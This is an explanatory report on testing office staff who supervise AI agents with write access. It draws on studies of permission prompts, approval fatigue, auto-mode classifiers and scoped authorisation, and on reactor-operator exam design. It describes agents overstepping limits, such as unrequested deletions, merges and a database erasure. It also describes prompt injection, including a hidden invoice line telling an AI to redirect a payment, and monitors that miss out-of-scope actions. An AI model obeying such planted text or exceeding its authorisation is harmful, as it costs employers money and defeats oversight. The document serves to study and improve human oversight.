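# Assessing whether staff can safely use AI tools that have write access

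## What staff do when an AI tool can change things, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in steps by using other software. Each use, such as running a command or updating a record, is a tool call. Many workplace agents now have write access, permission to change things outside the conversation, such as files, records, messages, payments and settings. When a chatbot without write access gives a bad answer, somebody has to act on it before it does any damage. An agent with write access can do the damage directly, in seconds, while the person who started it isn't watching.

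The operator is the member of staff who gives the agent its task and must notice and stop harmful actions. Airlines and nuclear power stations test their crews in simulators throughout their careers. Before an employer can run similar tests for operators, it needs a clear account of what the job involves and how it goes wrong.

### One task, from request to result

In an invented but ordinary case, an accounts clerk asks an AI agent to pay this month's approved invoices from the printing supplier and let the supplier know. The agent plans to find the invoices, match them to purchase orders, pay them, update the ledger and write to the supplier. It then reads the invoices in a shared folder, the emails they came with, and whatever it can find about the supplier's bank details. It makes tool calls to do this, but none of them changes anything. Next the agent creates a payment of £4,180 in the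 banking software, marks the invoices as paid and emails the supplier. It finishes with a short summary for the clerk.

The company granted write access well before the clerk typed anything, probably when somebody connected the agent to the bank and the ledger. The agent first uses that access when it makes the payment. A mistake starts to cost money at that point, though it may stem from something the agent read earlier.

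How much it costs depends on whether anyone can reverse the change, and that varies a good deal even within one task.

| Change | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Editing a shared document | Usually, if the software keeps earlier versions |
| Overwriting a ledger entry or customer record | Yes, if the system keeps the old value and someone notices before others rely on the new one |
| Creating a payment | Easily while it awaits release; afterwards only with help from the bank or the recipient |
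| Sending an email outside the company | No, for practical purposes |
| Deleting files or a database | Only from a backup |

Software teams have already experienced the kind of error in the bottom row. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists irreversible errors by coding agents, from single deleted files to database erasures by the agent of Replit, a coding platform. It also mentions mistakes that enter live systems unnoticed. These can be nearly as bad, because a change that was easy to reverse on Monday may be hard to reverse by Friday, when other work depends on it.

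### Four points of control

Most field evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software development, because developers adopted agents early. Dhanorkar and her co-authors interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, agreeing a plan, watching the agent as it runs, and checking afterwards. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The researchers acknowledge that the four categories partly reflect their interview questions, which covered what people did before, during and after a run, but the categories are still useful for describing the clerk's job.

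The first task is to set limits on what the agent can do. Some of the developers spent a lot of time writing standing instructions for the agent and keeping lists of things it must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. One used an agent that another team had set up, and could not choose which model it ran on. An accounts clerk is likely to be in that last position, so it makes no sense for a test to mark operators down for limits that only the IT department can set.

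Next, the operator can agree a plan with the agent before it starts. The developers revised draft plans, supplied fragments of the solution and cut large tasks into small pieces that they could check separately. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. A request may leave out things that would be obvious to a colleague, and the agent fills the gaps itself. One developer had left an agent alone on a project and found that it made an important technical decision, then made a conflicting one elsewhere hours later. In field observations by Huang and colleagues, which Dhanorkar and colleagues cite, experienced developers also kept steering and editing because they thought output from a single request was unreliable. For the clerk, agreeing a plan might mean asking where the agent will get the bank details.

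While the agent runs, the operator can follow a log and stop it partway. Many tools also show permission prompts, which let the operator approve or deny an action before it runs. The developers seldom watched. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took far too long. Correcting an agent mid-run often failed, and one developer had given up on it and would instead stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers suspect the developers seldom watched because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. If so, their habit is a poor guide to what an operator should do when an agent works unattended for hours.

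The developers talked most about checking the agent's work afterwards. They compared versions, ran tests and read the changed code. This was slow because code that somebody else wrote is harder to follow, and because each time the agent fixed a fault, the reviewer had to go over everything again in case the fix had altered other parts.

So the developers took shortcuts. They skimmed the agent's work, treated the agreed plan as a record of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was right. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they knew least about. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and took agreement between them as reassurance.

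Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and that seems fair for much software work. Several developers adjusted their effort to the stakes: one read and approved every line of serious code, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This view is harder to defend for an office agent with access to a bank account. A developer can usually reject a bad change before it reaches customers, but a clerk who looks only at the final summary may learn of a payment after the money has gone. The interviews describe habits; measuring how often people catch a harmful action takes experiments.

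### Three ways the payment can go wrong

Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads that makes it do something its user did not ask for. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains the weakness. Agents built on language models generally receive trusted instructions and outside data together, with no clear separation between them. An attacker can therefore put instructions in an email, file or website disguised as normal working material. In its trials, CAISI used planted text to try to make an agent send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and to make it email a suspect link to everyone the user was due to meet. In the clerk's case, an invoice might contain a line of tiny white type telling any AI system to pay into a different account.

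A stale source is a once-correct document or record that people or software still use after something newer has replaced it. Suppose the printing supplier changed banks in March. The supplier database has the new account, but a spreadsheet in the shared folder still has the old one, and the agent takes the account details from the spreadsheet. The agent then sends a payment to the old account, which was correct last year, without any attack or deception being involved.

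An unauthorised action is anything the agent does that goes beyond what its user asked for or was entitled to allow, whatever the cause. Suppose the clerk asks only for a payment, but the agent finds two entries for the supplier, merges them and deletes one along with its payment history. Less obviously, an action can be unauthorised even if the user approved it. If the clerk may approve payments only up to £2,000, clicking "approve" on £4,180 does not make the payment authorised.

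These categories overlap because prompt injection and stale sources are causes, while "unauthorised" describes whether an action falls outside the permission given. A successful injection will normally produce an unauthorised action, but a stale source often won't, at least in the everyday sense, because the clerk did want to pay the supplier.

The clerk could see the same permission prompt for the injected payment and the stale one: "Pay £4,180 to the printing supplier, account ending 2291." Nothing in it looks odd, so to catch either payment the clerk has to compare the account number with a record that the agent did not use. Opening the agent's source may reveal an injection if the planted text is visible. If the source is stale, opening it can falsely reassure the clerk, because the old spreadsheet looks official and matches the prompt, and its date may be the only clue. The deleted supplier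 entry is easier to spot because a request to pay invoices shouldn't involve a deletion. The clerk can catch it without a second document, as long as the prompt describes the action accurately and the clerk is in the habit of reading prompts.

### Knowing the rule, applying it, and applying it on a busy day

That habit can weaken in at least two ways. In approval fatigue, an operator reviews each permission prompt less carefully as the prompts accumulate. In automation complacency, an operator checks less because the system has usually been right. Either can occur without the other. A clerk who gets sixty prompts before lunch may distrust the agent and still click through them, while a clerk who gets none may stop opening the summaries after three months without errors. Lawyers and regulators more often use a related term, automation bias, for the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's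 output. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it in developers who were working with unfamiliar material.

An employer asking whether a clerk can use the agent safely could therefore be asking about knowledge, competence or everyday performance. Knowledge means the clerk can state the rule, which is to check bank details against the supplier database before paying. Competence means the clerk can apply the rule in a realistic case, where nobody has mentioned bank details and the only cue is four digits in a prompt. Everyday performance means the clerk does apply it when busy, for example late on the last afternoon of the month with the supplier on the phone.

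A quiz measures only knowledge, partly because it lacks time pressure but mostly because the question alerts people to the problem. Anyone who reads "which of these invoices contains a prompt injection?" already knows that there is an injection, that it is in an invoice, and that they need to find it. At work, a clerk has to think of checking for one, unprompted, while doing something else. A wrong quiz answer is still informative, since someone who does not know the rule is unlikely to follow it except by luck, but a right answer does not establish competence or performance. A realistic simulation can assess competence, though people may well behave better in a simulation than at their desks.

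Employers currently have little evidence to help them assess even what staff know about AI. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, corporate or public, did what EU law then called for. They argue that company courses mostly teach people to get good output from the tools, and that someone can do this fluently without recognising when a model's output is misleading. They also cite Lintner's 2024 review, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were made for students and general populations.

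### What EU law requires

Three articles of the EU's AI Act are relevant to operators. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Article 4 covers staff who deal with AI systems of any kind. Articles 14 and 26 concern only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring and credit scoring and certain safety components of regulated products.

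From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. Legislators gave the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change, and held that a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation. Employers must still take account of what their staff already know and the setting in which they use the system.

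The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design and supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe halt. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises this requirement as hard to enforce and too focused on providers, when the bias also arises from design and context. The clerk with sixty prompts illustrates the objection, because the employer sets the clerk's workload and being aware of the bias does not reduce it.

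Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must also keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months, which helps with checking afterwards.

Neither article applies yet. The 2026 regulation didn't change their wording but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The clerk's payment agent probably isn't high-risk, in which case only Article 4 of the three is relevant to it.

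None of the three articles requires a practical test of staff. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reproduces on its page *Article 4* answers that the Commission gave under the older, stricter wording. Under that wording, employers did not have to measure what their staff knew or obtain a certificate. They could keep an internal record of training, but simply asking people to read the instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient". The softer duty now in force can hardly require more. Article 26 comes closest to requiring a test, because an employer who must appoint somebody competent needs some reason to think they are, but it does not specify what that reason should be. The Commission may clarify this in the guidelines that the amended Act provides for on Articles 14 and 26.

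Velasco and colleagues propose a documented competence assessment for people who oversee high-risk systems, with a review at least once a year or whenever the system changes. They advise against certificates for now because nobody has validated a way to measure whether the training improves understanding.

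## How often people catch a harmful action by an AI agent

Experiments on how often people stop harmful actions usually rely on planted faults, which are harmful or wrong agent actions put into a scenario or real work to see whether the operator catches them. In the main experiments so far, people stopped between one in seven and two in three planted faults. Much of that spread is due to the experiments giving people very different numbers of faults to find and very different reasons to look for them. Most participants were judging code or computer commands, so the figures apply to an accounts clerk only by analogy.

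### Approving actions one at a time

In the largest controlled experiment, 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a clearly dangerous command, the lowest rate found. Anthropic paid for the experiment and sells Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run commands on its user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a research vendor put the paid testers through coding sessions in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

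Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already dealt with 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain the difference. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start.

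Anthropic published the result to justify a product change in which software would take over most of these approvals. That is a reason to check what the result leaves out, though it doesn't make the number wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so some of the 143 may have refused out of general caution rather than because they recognised the danger. The testers also had little at stake, since the code and data weren't theirs. Each tester saw only one planted fault, so the result measures how often the group caught it but not how reliable any one person is. A tester who approved the bad command might have caught the next nine, so an employer who wants to know how reliably a particular clerk catches harmful actions would need to plant more than one.

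People did far better in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock, but largely because of the game's conditions. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a software developer's write-up on scalex.dev, reports that the average player missed about a third of the threats, over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the players knew to expect them. Harmful actions at work are much rarer, which makes it harder to stay alert for them. The players were also self-selected, many of them readers of a technology forum, and the same person could play repeatedly.

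So the game is a poor guide to how often staff would catch a threat. It is more useful for comparing kinds of threat, since they all appeared under the same conditions.

| Type of command | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Plant a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out, or running outside code | Contact an unknown server | 33.4% |
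| Reaching beyond the task | Open the file that holds cloud passwords | 35.0% |

The command players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It looks routine, but it runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and its text appeared in the log just above the prompt. Players missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks of the same general type. An office worker asked to approve "run month-end routine" faces much the same problem.

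Players also blocked a lot of legitimate work. They refused 59% of the time when the agent tried to fetch software packages from the company's own internal server, and 45% of the time when it tried to clear out old build files. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Because someone can catch every threat by blocking nearly everything, testers also need to measure wrongful refusals with harmless controls, which are legitimate actions that resemble planted faults.

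Some commands had no clear right answer. For example, players split almost evenly on whether to let the agent read a type of settings file that some developers use to store passwords and others use for nothing sensitive. The author concedes that the objection to this item is fair. Anyone testing staff has to supply the missing fact, such as whether the file contains passwords, or the test will penalise people for guessing differently from its writer.

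### People outside software, and actions they might have wanted

One experiment used everyday tasks and participants who didn't work in software. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed 113 US residents who supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and some tidying up afterwards. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that went beyond what the user had asked for.

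The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked the seven harmful actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the required ones 94.1% of the time. Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

None of the seven was an attack, and some users might have welcomed a few of them. A traveller who agrees to $12 of travel insurance, for example, may want it. Yan therefore separates what the task authorised from what the participant preferred, and bases the blocking rate on the first. This distinction causes less trouble at work, because a clerk is spending the employer's money and the employer can say what the clerk may approve. A fair test still has to tell the clerk what those limits are.

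In a second group of 44 people, a language model reviewed the actions first and referred ten of the 18 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants saw fewer routine prompts as a result, but they still approved those seven actions 46.1% of the time.

A third group, of 35 people, set standing rules beforehand of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The comparison is weaker than a fully random one because Yan assigned the later recruits only to this group. It still suggests that an "ask" rule can make people feel protected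 without reliably stopping excessive actions.

### Checking work that looks finished

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested in a laboratory how well people check an agent's work afterwards. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks, using an agent that edited their file directly. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not expose. The researchers told participants at the start that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

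Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). In one task, the agent's code for keeping a running total of a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and testing a cancelled charge would not.

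Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the participant did more than run the compulsory checks. But in 23 attempts the extra work was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant. In four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. An assessor who recorded only whether people had checked would have passed most of those who handed in faulty work.

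Participants' confidence didn't distinguish good work from bad. They rated their confidence four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 silent defects they failed to fix. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If this holds outside programming, the most enthusiastic users of a tool may not be its safest supervisors, and a clerk's knowledge of bookkeeping may matter more than enthusiasm for the tool.

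The task mattered even more than skill. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in the hardest one, so two equally careful people could get opposite results if they were given different tasks.

The improvement in the second round is also hard to interpret, because participants may have learned to supervise the agent or may have learned to expect traps in the experiment. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had failed a task that seemed to go well, concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Across the group, people were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but their checks were better targeted and they read the results more accurately.

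Seeing the agent fail may sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, people did no better after a visible failure than before one. The defects were also errors in small pieces of code, and missing one is not quite the same as approving a deletion or a payment.

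### Watching the agent work

Supervising an agent live brings another problem, because people tend to look where the agent is looking. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this using websites with dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. A common example is a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. Twenty-two people did eight tasks on their own and eight more while watching a recording of OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator. They could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

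In ten of the 16 tasks, the manipulation succeeded less often in supervised agent runs than with people working alone. In four others it never succeeded in either condition, and in two it succeeded more often in the supervised runs. For pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, the avoidance rate was 33.3% for people working alone and 80% in supervised runs. Each figure is based on about 11 people, so one person can change it by about nine percentage points.

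Operator itself probably accounts for much of the avoidance seen under human supervision. When Tang and colleagues tested the agent on its own, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Under supervision, avoidance was above 90% for the same 11, but ranged from 25% to 82% for the five on which the agent would normally leave the decision to a person.

Participants also noticed manipulation less often while supervising the agent. When asked whether they had seen any, they answered "no" in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. One said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones". The clerk with the payment prompt similarly looks at the account number the agent picked, not at the record it passed over.

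Some participants protected themselves without noticing the manipulation. They abandoned the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This caution is sensible, but every website in the experiment contained a manipulation, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks it would also have stopped.

### What people do when nobody is testing them

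Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users catch harmful actions. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They clearly do engage with plans, though they may be rejecting an approach they dislike more often than a dangerous one. Many users have also stopped seeing prompts for some commands, as 62% have either switched off permission checks at some point or told the tool not to ask again about a given kind of command.

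Practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. Three-quarters sensibly look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and nearly two-thirds do so when a request is unexpected. But "npm run analyze" triggers neither habit, because it looks like a routine command and comes when one is expected.

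*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), another developer survey, found that developers who were more aware of the risks did not approve agents' actions more carefully. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are also self-reports, and those developers' tools or workload could explain the difference. Still, the findings suggest that warning staff about the dangers may not be enough as an employer's main safeguard.

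Records of real work show a similar drift. According to *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code approved 27.9% of submissions in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while the share for which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The code may have improved over the same period. Reviewers also took longer over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they were simply approving code more and more quickly, though a growing backlog could explain the added time.

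Approval also fails when the user has no fair chance to catch a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompting, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. These are only reported cases, so they can't give a failure rate, but they do show that an employer can wrongly blame the operator when the problem was a bad prompt.

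### The case for letting software decide

Anthropic's argument for auto mode is that if people stop 14% of dangerous commands and software stops 89%, it seems reasonable to let the software decide. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate AI check) judges proposed actions and blocks the ones it considers dangerous. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps, so whether to let the software decide is also a question for office staff.

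Human approval added almost no protection beyond the classifier's against obvious dangers in a stream of routine prompts. Of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw, the classifier blocked 937, including 800 that a person had approved. People blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Anthropic's other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among real sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may choose different modes for different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical. In a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks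 on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than auto mode.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. Willison also notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. One worry is that a software package's instructions could tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests, and a classifier could classify this as ordinary setup work. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools they could use to do harm.

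### Where the software lacks the facts

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, but many actions are harmful only because of something the command doesn't show, such as who owns a file. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 requests they built around such cases. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket, on a system where other people had similar-looking jobs.

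The agent attempted 253 changes. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones, partly because it didn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the changes. Among the actions it checked, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

Ji and colleagues say that these rates are not comparable with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic had reported for real use at the time, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is less common in real work. No people took the same test, so the result doesn't show that a human would have done better. A person who knew that a job belonged to a colleague would probably have stopped, but without that knowledge they would have had little more to go on than the software.

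Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, reran the 128 requests in newer versions of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code). The agents' automatic checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. Switching to a stronger model didn't reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that the checkers would have needed to know but that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up.

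The researchers then added one statement of the rules to each request, for instance that the agent could delete only items belonging to a named person in a named environment. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
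| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first set because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. The agents improved too. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the added statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

These effects are large for so little writing, but Yang and colleagues took the statements from the answer key, so each was complete and correct. They did not test incomplete statements, such as a busy person might write. Some errors also remained with the clearest instructions. Codex's checker let through 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because it rated the likely damage as small or reversible.

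### Keeping people involved, but in fewer decisions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current tools wear down the attention and skill needed to supervise agents, by flooding people with fast, dense information and repeatedly asking for approval. They propose that developers build in deliberate pauses and help people regain their grasp of what the agent is doing. Employers would rotate staff, teach them to recognise fatigue, and make sure they keep practising the underlying job.

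This position paper does not test these remedies together on people supervising agents, but several of the results above support its diagnosis. People did worse after many prompts, and the reports of mishandled files include prompts that nobody could have judged properly. The 13.6% figure comes from a task that seems very likely to dull people's attention, so it does not show that people cannot supervise agents.

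Even so, better design probably won't make human approval of every routine command an effective safeguard. Where a classifier has done well in tests on similar work, the evidence supports letting it handle those commands, but not removing people from decisions that depend on facts it lacks. Anthropic itself still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers and colleagues rely on.

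That advice relies on people to stop the most serious actions, although Anthropic's own experiment is the best-known evidence that people are poor at reviewing actions. They may well concentrate harder when prompts are rare and the stakes are clear, but Anthropic offers no measurement of this. Yan's results are not encouraging, since people who saw ten prompts stopped no more of the excessive actions than those who saw 18. However, the stakes were imaginary, and ten prompts in a few minutes is still frequent.

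### The human tasks that remain to be tested

An employer whose agent has a good classifier can spend less effort testing whether staff spot an obviously destructive command. It matters more whether staff state what the agent is allowed to do. A test could give a clerk a realistic job and check whether they tell the agent which supplier to pay, the maximum amount, which record to take the bank details from, and what to leave alone.

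Staff also have to judge plans and decide what to do about actions the software blocks or refers to them. The second task deserves particular attention because a referral can look like another formality, and Yan's participants approved nearly half of the excessive actions the software referred to them. A test should include both legitimate and illegitimate referred actions, so that staff can't pass by refusing everything.

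High-stakes changes need their own scenarios, involving payments, deletions and messages that can't be unsent. These scenarios should give the clerk enough time and information to investigate, because the employer is asking for a considered decision, and a test that rushes people through fifty prompts wouldn't measure how well they make one.

People also still need to check the finished work, especially when the agent has relied on a stale source. The checkers in Claude Code and Qwen Code read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not what the tools return. If a clerk asked an agent to pay the printing supplier and the agent took the account number from an old spreadsheet, such a checker would see the request and the payment, but not the spreadsheet. The useful test is whether the clerk thinks to check the account number and then reads the result correctly.

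Many workplace agents have no independently tested classifier, and some still ask the operator to approve every action. Employers who use those tools also have to test how well staff handle routine approvals, with enough planted faults and harmless controls to assess each person. Scores may be low, and the remedy may be a different tool or fewer permissions rather than more training.

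## How simulator tests are designed for reactor operators and airline crews

Reactor operators and airline pilots spend much of their time supervising automated equipment that usually works, and they have to step in when it doesn't. Regulators in both industries require practical tests of this work, based on an analysis of the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the people who run American power reactors, prescribes the test design in detail in *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, Revision 12, September 2021). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets airlines design much of their own testing, as long as they document the analysis behind it.

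### Choosing what to test

An applicant for a reactor operator's licence takes a written exam and an operating test. The operating test combines short individual tasks with simulated incidents that a crew handles. Exam writers choose topics from an NRC catalogue of knowledge and abilities, each with an importance rating from a panel of NRC and industry experts. They leave out low-rated topics unless there is a good reason to include one, such as a recent incident. They also check their choices against the plant's job and task analysis, if it has one. A plant can't keep a topic out of the exam on the grounds that its training never covered that topic.

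Scenario writers also draw on reports of what has gone wrong at the plant and elsewhere, and on the plant's risk assessment, which estimates how combinations of failures could damage the reactor core. The most likely routes to core damage are obvious choices for a scenario. The NRC also tells writers not to overlook human actions that the risk analysts took for granted. An accident may look unlikely only because the analysts assumed that somebody would always close a certain valve in time. A company that considers payment fraud a low risk "because the clerk checks the bank details" makes the same kind of assumption and has the same reason to test it.

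### Short tasks with a definite result

The NRC calls the individual tasks job performance measures. Someone applying to be a reactor operator normally does 15 of them, four on administrative work and 11 on plant systems. For each one, the author writes down the starting conditions, the instruction to begin, and the result that counts as success, and marks at least two critical steps that the applicant has to get right. The NRC does not allow tasks that consist of a single step or of looking up an answer. In its *Determine H2 Recombiner Power Settings*, for example, the applicant works out how much power to give two hydrogen recombiners. The right answer for the first recombiner is 65.28 kW, and the examiner accepts anything from 64.77 to 65.79 kW.

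In four to six of the 11 systems tasks, the normal method won't work. For example, a pump may fail to start, and the applicant has to recognise the problem and switch to another procedure. The opening instruction must not reveal this. In the NRC's question-and-answer document *Operator Licensing Program Feedback* (2025), one questioner objects that putting faults in four tasks out of ten teaches people to expect broken controls. The NRC replies that some tasks show little about an applicant's understanding unless the normal method fails, and that the exam must not become predictable.

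That is a reasonable answer for a test of whether someone can handle a fault. The objection is stronger for a test of whether someone will notice a fault, because people who expect one look harder, as in the command-approval game. A test of an AI tool's operator therefore needs plenty of tasks with no fault.

### Putting events in order

A simulator scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes and tests up to three applicants as a crew. It tends to begin with routine work, continue with failures of individual components or instruments, and build to a major event, such as a serious loss of cooling water. Something else then fails while the crew is following its emergency procedures.

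| Part of the scenario | NRC target |
|---|---|
| Abnormal events before the emergency | 2–4 |
| Major events | 1–2 |
| Further failures during the emergency | 1–2 |
| Critical tasks chosen beforehand | At least 2 |

Only the last row is a fixed requirement. An examiner can approve a good scenario that misses the other targets, but has to record why.

Test writers can hide faults in the routine work. For instance, a valve might stick in its current position and cause no trouble until the crew changes the reactor's power. The NRC prefers faults that develop gradually, because a sudden failure often leaves the crew with little to do but watch. With a small leak, examiners can see whether the crew takes it into account in everything they do next. However, test writers shouldn't let every small leak turn into a rupture, or applicants will learn to expect one.

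The timing of faults also affects what examiners can learn. If two faults come close together, the second may hide the first. If nothing happens for a long time, applicants become anxious because they know something will go wrong. Examiners therefore often start an event when the plant reaches a certain state or the crew completes an action, rather than at a fixed time.

The number of faults is a poor guide to difficulty. The NRC gives more weight to how much the crew has to work out and how many actions they have to take. Most of the required events count only if the applicant does something an examiner can verify, such as operating a control, and phoning a colleague to do it doesn't count. An examiner could verify that the accounts clerk denied a payment or opened the supplier's record, but not that the clerk read a prompt carefully.

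### What makes a task critical

A critical task is an action that the operator must take or avoid before a stated limit is reached, because safety depends on it. Under the NRC's rules, an action qualifies if it directly restores a safety function such as cooling the core, if the emergency procedures call for it and the whole response depends on it, or if it prevents a threat to the plant's safety. Industry groups keep lists of critical tasks for standard accidents. Scenario writers can consult these lists, but the NRC hasn't reviewed them, and whether an action is critical depends on what else has failed in the scenario.

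Starting a safety system by hand, for example, is a critical task only if the system should have started automatically and didn't. Likewise, denying a deletion isn't a critical task for the clerk if the agent's classifier would have blocked it anyway.

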